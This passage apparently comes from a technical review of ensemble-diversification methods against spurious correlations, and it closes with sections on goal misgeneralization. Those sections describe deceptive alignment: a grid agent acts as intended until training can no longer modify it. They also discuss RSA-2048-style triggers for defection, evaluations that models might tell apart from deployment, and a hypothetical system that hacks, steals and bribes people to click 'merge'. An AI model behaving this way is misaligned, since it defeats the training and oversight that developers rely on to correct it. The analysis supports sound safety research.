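Scimeca and colleagues also used real images with new combinations to choose $\gamma$. The comparison may have put real images at a disadvantage, because the real set seems to have been only 30% as large as the training set. When they matched the real set to the training set's size, the number of models that moved away from the ethnicity shortcut under the mutual-information loss rose from 6 to 24. The diffusion results are still the best evidence that a generator can create useful combinations from fully correlated data, but they do not yet show that a developer could do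 this without any separating inputs.

### Later generators for images and text

Other work on diffusion models gives less reason for hope about correlated data. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) concerns generators that produce an image to match a given condition, such as a class. Standard versions learn how conditions and images occur together in the training data, so any spurious correlation there "inevitably" biases what they generate. This fits the interval that Scimeca and colleagues observed. A generator that matches its data more closely is a worse source of separating inputs.

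Several recent methods therefore recombine features on purpose. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, train a network to separate an image's foreground from its background. They fill the gap left by the foreground, then combine the foregrounds with other backgrounds. They report that the method works even when no training image breaks the correlation, and that people need to label patches in only a few hundred images. The method also requires someone to know that the background is the problem.

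Their method doesn't use a disagreement-based ensemble, and perhaps doesn't need one. When a program puts a cow on sand, the right label is already known, so the picture can be added to the labeled training data. Disagreement is more useful when nobody knows which feature is misleading, and therefore what to cut out or which label to keep.

*SAGE* (2026) addresses that case, in which the spurious attributes are unobserved. It generates extra training images and a synthetic validation set using learned tokens that represent visual subgroups within a class. The tokens often match spurious attributes that nobody had labelled. Learning such tokens may be harder when the correlation is complete. If every cow in the data is on grass, there is no subgroup of cows on sand for a token to represent.

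For text, the closest equivalent comes from work on reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. The second score has to be very low because two reward models can also disagree about how good a good response is. The method then keeps the responses on which the models' disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations greater than on ordinary responses.

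This resembles D-BAT's search for a small change to an existing input, but it searches over whole responses. A language model can write a response that differs from earlier ones in its argument or tone, so the disagreement is more likely to be about a meaningful difference. The search still depends on the reward models having learned different things. If both reward long answers whether or not they are correct, both give a long wrong answer a high score, and a search for disagreement won't favor it.

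### Disagreement by recognising the dataset

Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT can fail by producing a second model that merely reverses the first one's rule on anything unlike the training data. Borrowed, perturbed and generated inputs all make it easier for D-BAT to fail this way.

On the MNIST–Fashion pairs, the D-BAT penalty can strongly favor a useless rule over a useful one. The rule "follow the digit, but do the opposite if the garment is neither a coat nor a dress" fits all the training labels and disagrees with the digit rule on every borrowed image. A model that has learned to classify by garment would disagree with the digit rule on only about half of those images, if the digits are paired with clothing at random. If both models are 90% confident on every image, the average penalty would be about 0.20 for the useless rule and 0.96 for the useful one. The test images all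 show coats or dresses, so the useless rule follows the digit on them and scores 50%.

Matching images are safer. About half of them repeat the pairings from training, where the labels already determine the answer. In the other half, the digit and garment conflict, so reversing the digit rule gives the same answer as following the garment.

Pagliardini and colleagues reached 89.0% with borrowed images, so networks evidently do not always learn the easy but useless rule. Their networks for the paired tasks were small, and outlines of clothing are fairly simple to learn. The 58.0% on cars and trucks is what one would expect if networks learned the useless rule more often when the intended feature was harder, although the low score could have other causes.

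Pagliardini and colleagues expect large models to be more prone to this, because a model with more capacity can more easily overfit the unlabeled inputs and find ways to disagree without using new features. They give this as one reason their best values of $\alpha$ ranged from 1 to 0.000001, with larger networks generally needing smaller values. The best value on Camelyon17 was the smallest they tried.

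However, the evidence about model size is confounded. Camelyon17's unlabeled images also resemble its training images, and on such images a strong push to disagree can force the second model into errors wherever the first is already right. Either this resemblance or the model's size would favour a small $\alpha$. These experiments don't show how a much larger model would behave, but the trend is discouraging for using borrowed inputs with one.

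Other researchers have used the same behaviour to detect distribution shift. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) trains classifiers to give the right labels on samples from the original distribution and to disagree with a target label on samples that may have shifted. Disagreement there is a sign that the inputs are different, whether or not the classifier has learned a meaningful new feature. In a disagreement-based ensemble, it matters a great deal whether the classifier has learned such a feature, and this can't be determined from the loss alone.

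Generated images can contain artifacts that distinguish them from real ones. *SAGE* describes an earlier method by Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer that trains on balanced synthetic images first and real images afterwards, so that the classifier does not learn these artifacts from a mixture of the two. DiffDiv is more exposed to this problem because it uses labels only for real images and applies its disagreement term only to generated ones. If the generated images share an artifact, the models could learn to disagree only when it is present.

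The DiffDiv tests used real images, so a model that had only learned to spot generated ones would still appear to rely on the shortcut. Most of the models did still rely on it. Artifacts in the generated images can't fully explain this, because most models also kept the shortcut when the disagreement images were real. But the poor results from early, unrealistic samples are consistent with models detecting artifacts. Scimeca and colleagues found that these samples left the ensemble's predictions nearly uniform, even though many of them showed new combinations.

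ACE may reduce the problem. Daniels and colleagues made its disagreement selective to avoid "artificial" disagreement on inputs where the hypotheses ought to agree. ACE also tends to place the boundary between answers where there are few inputs, on the assumption that human concepts have their boundaries there too. Neither feature prevents a hypothesis from recognising which dataset an input came from, because borrowed images can form their own cluster far from the training data, and a boundary between the two would then also fall where there are few inputs.

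Another precaution would be to put the labeled images through the same generator and keep their labels. Artifacts would then appear in both sets and no longer identify the unlabeled set. This would not work for the sandals, because the borrowed images there differ from the labeled ones in subject.

### What a generator has to have seen

In the cow and camel pictures, the animal and the background always vary together. The pictures include both cows and sand, and the diffusion results suggest that a generator trained on them may sometimes combine the two.

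CoinRun is different because the coin's position never varied in the original levels. A generator trained on those levels would have no second coin position to combine with other features. It might put a coin in the middle of a level by mistake, particularly early in training, but it would make many other mistakes, and most of them would not separate "get the coin" from "reach the end".

A generator with broader training can add variation that the original dataset lacks. Text-to-image models have been trained on images of deserts even if the cow dataset contains none, and *SAGE* describes several methods that use such models to break correlations. GPT-4 could write about forged bank websites for the measurement-tampering stories, but Roger and colleagues already knew that they wanted to detect tampering. If nobody suspects the relevant feature, nobody will ask for it, and it will appear only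 by chance among everything else the generator could vary.

Some diffusion models offer more control. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* describes a group of them, including Diff-SCM, that incorporate a causal graph of how the data came about. Such a graph can represent the animal and the background as separate causes of the picture. A program could then change one and leave the other alone, but only if the person who drew the graph had included the background.

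## The view that the training data can be enough

Whoever supplies a borrowed dataset, a generator or a causal graph needs some idea of what the training data lacks. Two groups have tried to do without extra inputs. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024), Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues make models disagree on the hardest training examples. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues make models depend on different parts of each training input.

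### Disagreeing on hard training examples

ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labeled training photographs in 1,000 classes, is an awkward case for DivDis and D-BAT. Rubinstein and colleagues point out that it is not even clear what images would break its correlations, let alone where to get them. Their method, Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED), treats every training image as a possible place to disagree and gives more weight to the ones that the ensemble gets wrong. The weight of training image $n$ is

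$$\alpha_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\left(\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \ell_b\right)^2}$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss of the ensemble's averaged output on that image, and $B$ is the small batch of images processed together. If a batch of four images has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7, the average is 0.5, so the three easy images each get a weight of 0.4 and the hard one gets 6.8. Squaring the average keeps all the weights small early in training, when losses are high on all images and don't reliably show which ones are hard.

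The full loss for $M$ models and $N$ training images is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SED}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{main}} + \frac{\lambda}{N M (M-1)} \sum_{n} \sum_{m<l} \alpha_n\, \mathcal{A}\big(p^m(x_n), p^l(x_n)\big)$$

The first term measures error on the labels. $\mathcal{A}$ is the D-BAT penalty, extended to more than two classes, and $p^m(x_n)$ is the probabilities that model $m$ gives for image $x_n$. $\lambda$ controls the strength of the disagreement penalty. Training treats each weight $\alpha_n$ as a constant, so the models cannot lower the loss by shrinking it. To save time, SED applies the penalty to one random pair of models in each batch. With five models, this cut one pass through the data from 585 seconds to 53.

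The two terms conflict on hard images, because two models cannot both label an image correctly and disagree about it. SED therefore allows some errors on hard training images so that its models differ more.

### Results on ImageNet

Rubinstein and colleagues compared SED with ordinary ensembles and with their own versions of DivDis and D-BAT. They tested on ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as paintings and cartoons, and on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers. DivDis and D-BAT used ImageNet-R images as their unlabeled set. The table gives accuracy for ensembles of five.

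| Method | ImageNet-A, averaged | ImageNet-R, averaged | ImageNet-R, best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 39.9% | 46.3% | 44.9% |
| Ordinary ensemble, varied training settings | 39.9% | 46.5% | 45.4% |
| DivDis | 36.3% | 41.8% | 40.8% |
| D-BAT | 37.8% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| SED | 43.0% | 48.7% | 45.3% |

SED did best when the models' outputs were averaged, and it beat two methods that had access to the ImageNet-R images. This result is weaker evidence against extra inputs than it seems.

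DivDis and D-BAT also did worse than the ordinary ensembles, so beating them here is weak evidence about the value of separating inputs. Those methods address data in which a single shortcut predicts every label, and ImageNet has no known shortcut of that kind.

The last column matters more for a method that trains diverse models and then chooses one. SED's best single model was no better than the best one from an ordinary ensemble with varied settings. SED's advantage came from averaging, which helps when models make different mistakes, even if none of them has found a better rule.

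The hard examples may not explain that advantage. When Rubinstein and colleagues applied the penalty to all pairs of models instead of one random pair, accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 48.1% to 44.9%, about the same as a single model's 44.7%. They also noticed that random pairing sometimes produces diversity without any disagreement term. With the smaller ResNet18 network, SED and an ordinary ensemble both scored 20.8%.

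SED did better at detecting unfamiliar images. Rubinstein and colleagues score each image by how varied the models' answers are:

$$\eta(x) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} \max_m p^m_c(x)$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $p^m_c(x)$ is the probability that model $m$ gives to class $c$. If five models give probability 1 to the same class, the sum is 1, and if each gives probability 1 to a different class, it is 5. The next table gives the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher score than an ordinary ImageNet image.

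| Unfamiliar images | DivDis | D-BAT | SED |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.969 | 0.971 | 0.977 |
| OpenImages | 0.939 | 0.939 | 0.941 |
| ImageNet, lightly corrupted | 0.600 | 0.599 | 0.681 |
| ImageNet, heavily corrupted | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.894 |

The larger gains, on corrupted images, came from the SED ensemble that detected corruption best, which classified only 1.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. Its five models typically gave five different answers to each photograph. The SED ensemble for the other two rows was 82.9% accurate on ordinary photographs, compared with 85.2% for DivDis and D-BAT.

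### Hard examples and complete correlation

The cleanest evidence for using hard examples comes from a small test on the standard version of Waterbirds, where Rubinstein and colleagues turned off random pairing. The best of four SED models reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.5%, compared with 76.5% for ordinary training and 87.2% for DivDis, which used the validation images.

That training set still contains 240 birds on the "wrong" background, about 5% of the total. A model that relies on the background misclassifies them, so their losses are high. If each has 60 times the loss of an ordinary picture, these 240 pictures together receive about three quarters of the total weight. SED then pushes for disagreement mainly on the pictures that distinguish the bird rule from the background rule.

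When the correlation is complete, no training pictures break it. Hypotheses that fit every label agree on every training input, however much weight it gets. SED in effect uses the training set as its unlabeled set. This is the limiting case in which Benoit and colleagues expect DivDis and D-BAT to have chance-level accuracy. The hardest pictures might be birds half hidden by reeds, and disagreeing about them would only make some models worse at recognising them.

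Altering the training images does not necessarily help either. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes a method for satellite and aerial images that blurs 30% of the training images at random and trains a network's heads to disagree on the blurred ones. Blurring may help a detector notice unfamiliar images, but if cows appear only on grass in the training images, they still do after blurring.

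Recent results on language models are also discouraging. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, gave extra weight to the words and word fragments that models predicted badly. On text from a new distribution, the resulting ensembles were not significantly different from ensembles whose members varied only at random. This approach trains models to get hard examples right rather than to disagree about them, so the results are only indirect evidence about SED.

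### Making models depend on different parts of the input

Teney and colleagues compare how models respond to changes in an input, as well as the answers they give. An input gradient lists the rate at which a model's output changes with each number in the input. The large entries fall on the background pixels for a classifier that relies on grass, and on the cow for one that relies on the animal.

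For two classifiers $g_i$ and $g_j$ and a training input $h$, the penalty is

$$\delta_{ij}(h) = \nabla_h g_i^{\star}(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_j^{\star}(h)$$

where $g^{\star}$ is the score of the class that the classifier ranks first. The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when both classifiers depend on the same pixels in the same way. Training minimises

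$$\sum_i \mathcal{R}(g_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_k \delta_{ij}(h^k)$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the usual loss on the labels and $h^k$ is the $k$-th training input. For real photographs, Teney and colleagues use features from a pretrained network in place of pixels and multiply each gradient by those features.

The four-input example shows why this can work without a separating input. Suppose colour $C$ and shape $S$ can vary smoothly, and the two rules output $C$ and $S$, so their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Two models that both use colour have a penalty of 1 at each training input, while a colour model and a shape model have a penalty of 0. The penalty differs between these pairs even at (0,0) and (1,1), where the two rules give identical answers. The earlier limit on disagreement losses does not apply because a gradient also depends on the outputs for nearby inputs that nobody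 collected.

Teney and colleagues justify the penalty with a first-order approximation. Near a training input $h^{\mathrm{tr}}$,

$$g_i(h) \approx g_i(h^{\mathrm{tr}}) + (h - h^{\mathrm{tr}}) \cdot \nabla_h g_i^{\star}(h^{\mathrm{tr}})$$

The labels fix the first term, so it is about the same for every model. The penalty makes the second term differ, so the models' predictions differ more as inputs get further from the training data. But the approximation is only reliable close to a training input, and a picture of a cow in the desert is far from any picture of a cow on grass.

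### The four-image collages

Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. Each picture comes from one of two classes, and in training all four predict the label perfectly. Each of the four test sets randomizes three of the pictures to measure whether a model can use the remaining one, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

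Lee and colleagues later reimplemented the method and ran it on collages of the original size (16 pixels square) and on collages twice as wide and high. They also ran DivDis, using collages with independently chosen pictures as its unlabeled set. Each figure below is the accuracy of the best model for that picture.

| Method and collage size | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
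| Ordinary training, 32 models, 16 × 16 | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Gradient penalty, 96 models, 16 × 16 | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Gradient penalty, 16 models, 16 × 16 (reimplemented) | 99.7% | 86.3% | 65.9% | 60.8% |
| Gradient penalty, 16 models, 32 × 32 (reimplemented) | 99.8% | 49.6% | 52.0% | 49.7% |
| DivDis, 4 heads, 16 × 16 | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| DivDis, 4 heads, 32 × 32 | 96.5% | 73.0% | 69.2% | 52.7% |

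At the original size, the gradient penalty found all four features in data where every one of them predicted the label and no collage separated them. Ordinary training could not do this. With 96 models, the penalty came fairly close to the best the same network could do when only one picture was informative (89.7% for house numbers and 68.7% for vehicles).

On collages of double the size, the method found only the digit. Lee and colleagues suggest that the method is sensitive to the number of inputs because it compares models through their inputs. The models may also have differed only in which pixels of the digit they used. When Teney and colleagues trained models one after another, each new model used a different pixel of the same digit and never moved to another picture. Training the models together avoided this on small collages, but a larger digit has many more pixels to divide among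 the models. A faulty reimplementation is a less likely explanation, since with 16 models it did better than the published version at the original size. However, the larger collages may have needed different settings.

The gradient penalty also failed when the models shared all but their last layers. DivDis takes little compute because its models share these layers. Without that saving, the gradient method is harder to use with large networks.

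### Waterbirds and later attempts

On Waterbirds with a complete correlation, the reimplemented gradient penalty reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%, slightly below the 34.8% of an ordinary ensemble and far below DivDis. Lee and colleagues gave every method two models, which may have been too few, since Teney and colleagues found that collections of more than 64 seemed to work better. DivDis also had separating inputs, which the gradient method lacked, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best that gradient penalties can achieve.

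A successor method, described in *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022), did better on real images. It trains models under an independence constraint and then combines the features they find into a single model. According to Lee and colleagues, it still scored only 82.5% on the tumour images of Camelyon17, compared with 90.4% for DivDis.

Later work has looked for other ways to change which features a network learns. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers altered the activation function, the formula each unit of a network applies to its input. On collages of digits and photographs, some learned functions steered the network towards the digit and others towards the photograph, but with enough training it again relied mainly on the simple features. Yunis trained models in successive rounds using projected gradient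 descent, which restricts how a network's weights can change. The middle layers of models from later rounds held more information about the photographs. But in a broader test on new kinds of image, ensembles trained this way did not appear to improve on random ones.

Yunis had more success penalising similarity between the models' internal representations. This clearly beat random ensembles in image classification, but no version of it did in language modelling. So researchers can sometimes get a network to learn a neglected feature from fully correlated data, though they have mostly done it on small image problems.

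### Choosing a rule and knowing where it matters

Teney and colleagues argue that generalizing to new kinds of input always requires information beyond the training data, and that their method postpones the need for it until someone chooses a model. They needed some of it earlier in their test on photographs of activities, where training pictures showed climbing on rock and test pictures showed climbing on ice. The best of 64 models improved from 64.9% to 67.1%, but Teney and colleagues set the strength of the penalty using the test set, because they found no reliable way to set it without one.

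A map of a model's input gradients can supply the further information without a separating input, by showing which part of a collage the model uses. Lee and colleagues did something similar with two DivDis heads and a single training image that joined a digit to a photograph. The heads gave the same answer, but a visualization showed that one relied on the digit and the other on the photograph. Anyone who knew that the photograph should determine the label could choose between them.

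This kind of inspection works best when the features occupy different places in the image. A map would be less useful for telling colour from shape, since both belong to the same pixels. The inspection also requires a person to recognise the unwanted feature, which is easier for a patch of grass than for a subtle difference in tissue staining.

A developer also can't tell from a difference in gradients which realistic inputs will make two models give different answers. Two tumour classifiers might depend on different pixels and still agree on every slide from the next ten hospitals, or they might disagree on half the slides from the first. The gradients at the training images are the same in both cases. To find out which case applies, the developer needs slides from those hospitals or some other way to work out what the slides will look like.

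## The view that the inputs that matter cannot be foreseen

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, worry about inputs that, unlike slides from ten hospitals, developers cannot request before deployment. A system might pursue a proxy goal that matches the intended goal on every input available before deployment and differs only under a condition that is very rare or has not yet arisen. Until that condition arises, the unlabeled set could not contain an input that distinguishes the two goals.

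### The worry in its original texts

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers trained models that are themselves optimizers, meaning they search through possible actions or plans for ones that score high on an internal objective. Training selects such a model by how well its outputs do on the training data and does not select the objective directly, so any objective that leads to good outputs in training will pass.

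One example is a maze-running agent that earns a reward for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward until the agent enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. Another is a cleaning robot that has learned to maximise how often it sweeps a dusty floor. It cleans well until it gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again. A robot that instead maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner might vacuum up the soil in a potted plant.

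Hubinger and colleagues expect proxy goals like these to be common. If many objectives fit the training environment equally well, the intended one is only one of many that a model could learn. Proxies can also take less computation to pursue. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet people care about things like food and pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later before it had a reason to avoid doing so.

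Blue doors are easy to supply, but deceptive alignment is a harder case. A deceptively aligned system has some other objective but behaves as intended because it has learned that training will modify it if it scores badly. Hubinger and colleagues think this requires the system to have an objective that extends beyond the next modification, to understand that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and to expect the threat of modification to end.

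They illustrate this with an agent that runs five times on a small grid. Training can modify the agent after each of the first two runs, but not later. The developers want it to go to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B in the first run, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it can go to B in the remaining three. An agent that does this behaves during training exactly like one that has the intended objective.

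Shah and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the model contains a search procedure. They compare a model that does its task as intended with one that has another goal but knows that bad behaviour might get it shut down. The two behave the same way in training, even if the developers score every action correctly.

Shah and colleagues also describe a more ordinary failure. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, an AI assistant learns to arrange a user's social life. She usually meets friends in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "arrange the meeting she would prefer" fit the training data equally well. When the pandemic arrives and she wants video calls, the assistant keeps booking restaurants and tries to talk her into going. They point out that many features never vary in any training set, and a learned goal could depend on any of them, such as the absence of a major world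 war, cheap clean water in rich countries, or the fact that quantum computers have not replaced ordinary ones.

### Recent versions

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is optimal for both in every situation available for training. They prove that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new situations, provided that the two goals call for very different behaviour somewhere else and that the training method might produce any agent that is fully capable in the available situations.

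They apply this to honesty. Suppose an AI system learns from an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. Even if the engineer never makes a mistake in training, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" fit the labels equally well. The two give different answers on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. The theorem requires only that the engineer would be wrong in some situation outside training.

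The proof by Friedl and colleagues assumes that training does not favour any fully capable agent over another, but real training methods do. They show that such a method cannot guarantee honesty, but they do not estimate how often it would fail.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document. Its author was one of the group that first set out the worry in 2019. The author thinks the language models of the time were mostly well aligned and the misaligned behaviour seen so far was easy to detect. The author is mainly concerned about reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which could reward a system for gathering resources and influence. In early 2024 the author put the chance of a catastrophic problem from such training at 20% to 25%. Two years later the author still considered this the most worrying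 possibility, but wrote that developers had hardly encountered it yet because they had done little training of that kind.

### A third feature that never varies

Adding a third feature, $T$, to the four-input example with colour $C$ and shape $S$ can show what a disagreement-based ensemble would miss. $T$ is 0 in every input anyone can collect. The unlabeled set can otherwise be ideal and contain both mixed pairs of colour and shape. The intended rule is to follow $S$. A rival rule follows $S$ unless $T$ is 1, when it gives the opposite answer.

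| Input (C, S, T) | Available | "Follow S" | "Follow S unless T is 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | yes | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | yes | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | yes | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | yes | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | no | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | no | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | no | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | no | 1 | 0 |

D-BAT can still use the mixed pairs to train its second model not to follow the colour rule. But the two rules in the table agree on every available input, so no disagreement loss can favour one over the other.

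There are also more than two candidates. The four unavailable rows can be filled in 16 ways, so 16 rules match the shape rule on every available row. Adding a second feature that never varies makes 12 of the 16 possible inputs unavailable and raises the number of matching rules to 4,096.

The gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues might separate the rival rule from the intended one, but only if $T$ were a number in the input and the rival rule's output changed smoothly with it. If $T$ had no effect up to 0.5 and then switched the output, the two rules would have the same gradient at $T = 0$.

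### Three ways for an input to be missing

$T$ might stand for something rare that already happens. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of a car that learns by imitating human drivers. Training might make the car better at predicting routine driving, and so better at imitation on average, but less safe when it meets rare hazards. Those hazards occur on real roads, so a large enough driving dataset would include some.

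An input that matters might also depend on something that does not exist yet. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, points out that developers cannot currently find out how an AI system would behave if someone had really cured cancer, invented nanotechnology or factored RSA-2048. RSA-2048, which Hubinger and colleagues also mention, is a 617-digit number published as a challenge to code-breakers. Anyone can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them, but nobody is known to have found the right pair. If a system's rule were "behave well until the factors appear", no developer could produce the input that would make the system misbehave. The COVID-19 pandemic is a milder example, because a developer in 2018 could have written conversations set in a pandemic, but only after thinking of the possibility.

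$T$ might instead be 1 only when a system has a real opportunity to act against its developers. Carlsmith calls these situations "dangerous inputs". Developers cannot safely test a system on them, because a system that takes the opportunity does real harm, and the developers may not get a second try. Fewer tests are safe as systems become more capable. A system that is very good at manipulation could be dangerous in any long conversation, and one that is very good at hacking could be dangerous to run behind ordinary computer security. Developers can stage a fake opportunity, but *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem for eval realism* argues that such tests are reassuring only to the extent that the model cannot reliably tell them from deployment.

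These conditions can overlap. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a deceptively aligned system might wait for an opportunity so rare that it probably wouldn't come up in training.

### What sampling can and cannot find

Collecting more inputs helps with conditions that already occur. If a share $p$ of all inputs separates two goals, a random sample of $n$ inputs contains at least one of them with probability

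$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If one input in a million separates the goals, a sample of 100,000 inputs has about a 9.5% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3 million inputs.

A clean sample is less reassuring than it might seem. Suppose a developer can recognise separating inputs and finds none in 100,000. The highest rate still compatible with this at 95% confidence is the solution of

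$$(1 - p)^{100{,}000} = 0.05$$

which is about 3 in 100,000. A service that handles 10 million requests a day could then receive up to 300 separating inputs a day. This might be acceptable if each one led to an unwanted restaurant booking, but not if a single one could lead to a catastrophe.

Developers often do not know the rival goal, so they cannot recognise the inputs that separate it from the intended one. The ensemble is supposed to help with this, but a few such inputs among millions may contribute too little to the loss to change what the ensemble learns. Developers who have some idea of what to look for can do better than random sampling, for example by collecting driving data from near-misses.

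A larger sample does not help with conditions that have not occurred yet. The limit of 3 in 100,000 applies only to the conditions the sample was drawn from. A hundred million conversations from 2018 would show very precisely how often the COVID-19 pandemic affected people's plans that year, but would give no information about 2020. Similarly, a sample from a system that has never had a real opportunity to act against its developers cannot show what the system would do if it had one.

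### Agents that change their own inputs

A classifier's mistakes usually don't affect its next input, but an agent's actions do, so inputs collected from one agent may not resemble those another will encounter. Shah and colleagues demonstrated this in two simple grid worlds.

In Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, which destroy one monster each. The best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and then ran it for 200 steps. After the first 25 steps, trained agents have often destroyed all the monsters. This agent kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Here "no monsters left"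 corresponds to $T$, and the agent brought it about by succeeding at its task.

Longer training episodes solved that problem, and episodes of 100 steps worked almost as well as episodes of 200. Mistakes are harder to recover from in Tree Gridworld, where an agent earns points by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. The agent starts out clumsy, so trees are usually plentiful and chopping faster always earns more. "Chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" call for different behavior only when trees are scarce. As the agent improved, it cut down every tree in most of its worlds and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could not recover.

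Someone who collected unlabeled inputs from the clumsy agent would have found few in which trees were scarce. The sampling calculation treats $p$ as fixed, but for an agent, $p$ depends on its abilities and the goal it pursues. If trees cannot grow back, a developer who waits for the agent to produce separating inputs may get them only as the damage becomes permanent.

The records of a well-behaved agent can also be uninformative. A robot that cleans floors as intended has little reason to go near the potted plant, so its records may contain few inputs on which a dust-collecting robot would act differently. A deceptively aligned system could make the problem worse by cooperating while it looks for a condition under which it can defect.

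A more capable model can reach situations that a weaker one cannot, and *Alignment via Generalization* adds that it can exploit subtler gaps between what training measures and what developers want. A developer who tests a weaker version may therefore collect a representative sample of the inputs that version encounters and still miss the inputs that matter for its successor.

### Whether a goal with an exception is too complex to learn

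The table treats "follow S" and "follow S unless T is 1" equally, but training may favor the first. The main objection to the worry is that a goal with a rare exception is more complex than the same goal without it, and neural networks tend to learn simple rules. The exception also brings no benefit in training, where $T$ is always 0.

Suppose, as a rough model, that each extra bit needed to describe a rule halves its chance of being learned. An exception that takes 20 bits to describe would make a rule about a million times less likely. This is a good argument against any particular exception, such as "unless someone has factored RSA-2048", but a weaker one against exceptions in general, because there are also about a million 20-bit descriptions and their small chances add up. Most of these exceptions would be arbitrary, though, and few would lead to the competent pursuit of a harmful goal.

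In an analysis they call speculative, Hubinger and colleagues argue that a training method that penalises computation would discourage deceptive alignment, while one that favours short descriptions might encourage it. A deceptive system has to do its task and also look for chances to defect, which takes extra computation, though perhaps not much compared with a difficult task. But it may have a shorter description than a system with the intended objective built in, because it can work out what its developers want from its surroundings.

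The best reply to the objection is that some proxy goals, such as "obtain the reward signal", contain no exception. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system trained to write changes to software, which human programmers accept by clicking a "merge" button. The system has learned the goal of getting people to click the button. At first, it does this best by writing useful code. Later, when it can hack other computers unnoticed, it steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues consider the story itself quite implausible, but they know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

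$T$ is not part of this goal. It describes the system's circumstances, specifically whether the system can get clicks without writing useful code. "Write useful code unless you can seize the button" describes the system's behavior, and the length of that description is a poor guide to the complexity of what the system has learned. "Get people to click merge" may even be simpler than a full account of what makes code useful. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise says that reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that rewards it, can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

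The reply refutes the claim that simplicity protects the intended goal. The Waterbirds classifiers were already a counterexample, since they relied on the background rather than the bird. But the reply does not show that training tends to produce systems that seek reward, and one of Shah and colleagues' own experiments is evidence against this. An agent that could observe its own past rewards had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside a bot that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and accumulated penalties. The agent had learned to follow its partner, even though it could have used the rewards it observed to notice the mistake.

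In this experiment, as in CoinRun, the proxy was visible in the environment, and the researchers could easily build a situation that exposed it. Such cases may be unrepresentative, because an experiment can demonstrate a proxy goal only if someone can build a separating input. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to misgeneralize, so the examples reveal little about how likely the problem is. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines more systematically whether knowledge of an agent's training can predict its behaviour in an unseen environment, using agents from over 100 training pipelines and testing each in over 250 new environments. Reliable predictions would be valuable where separating inputs are unavailable, but researchers can check them only in environments they can build.

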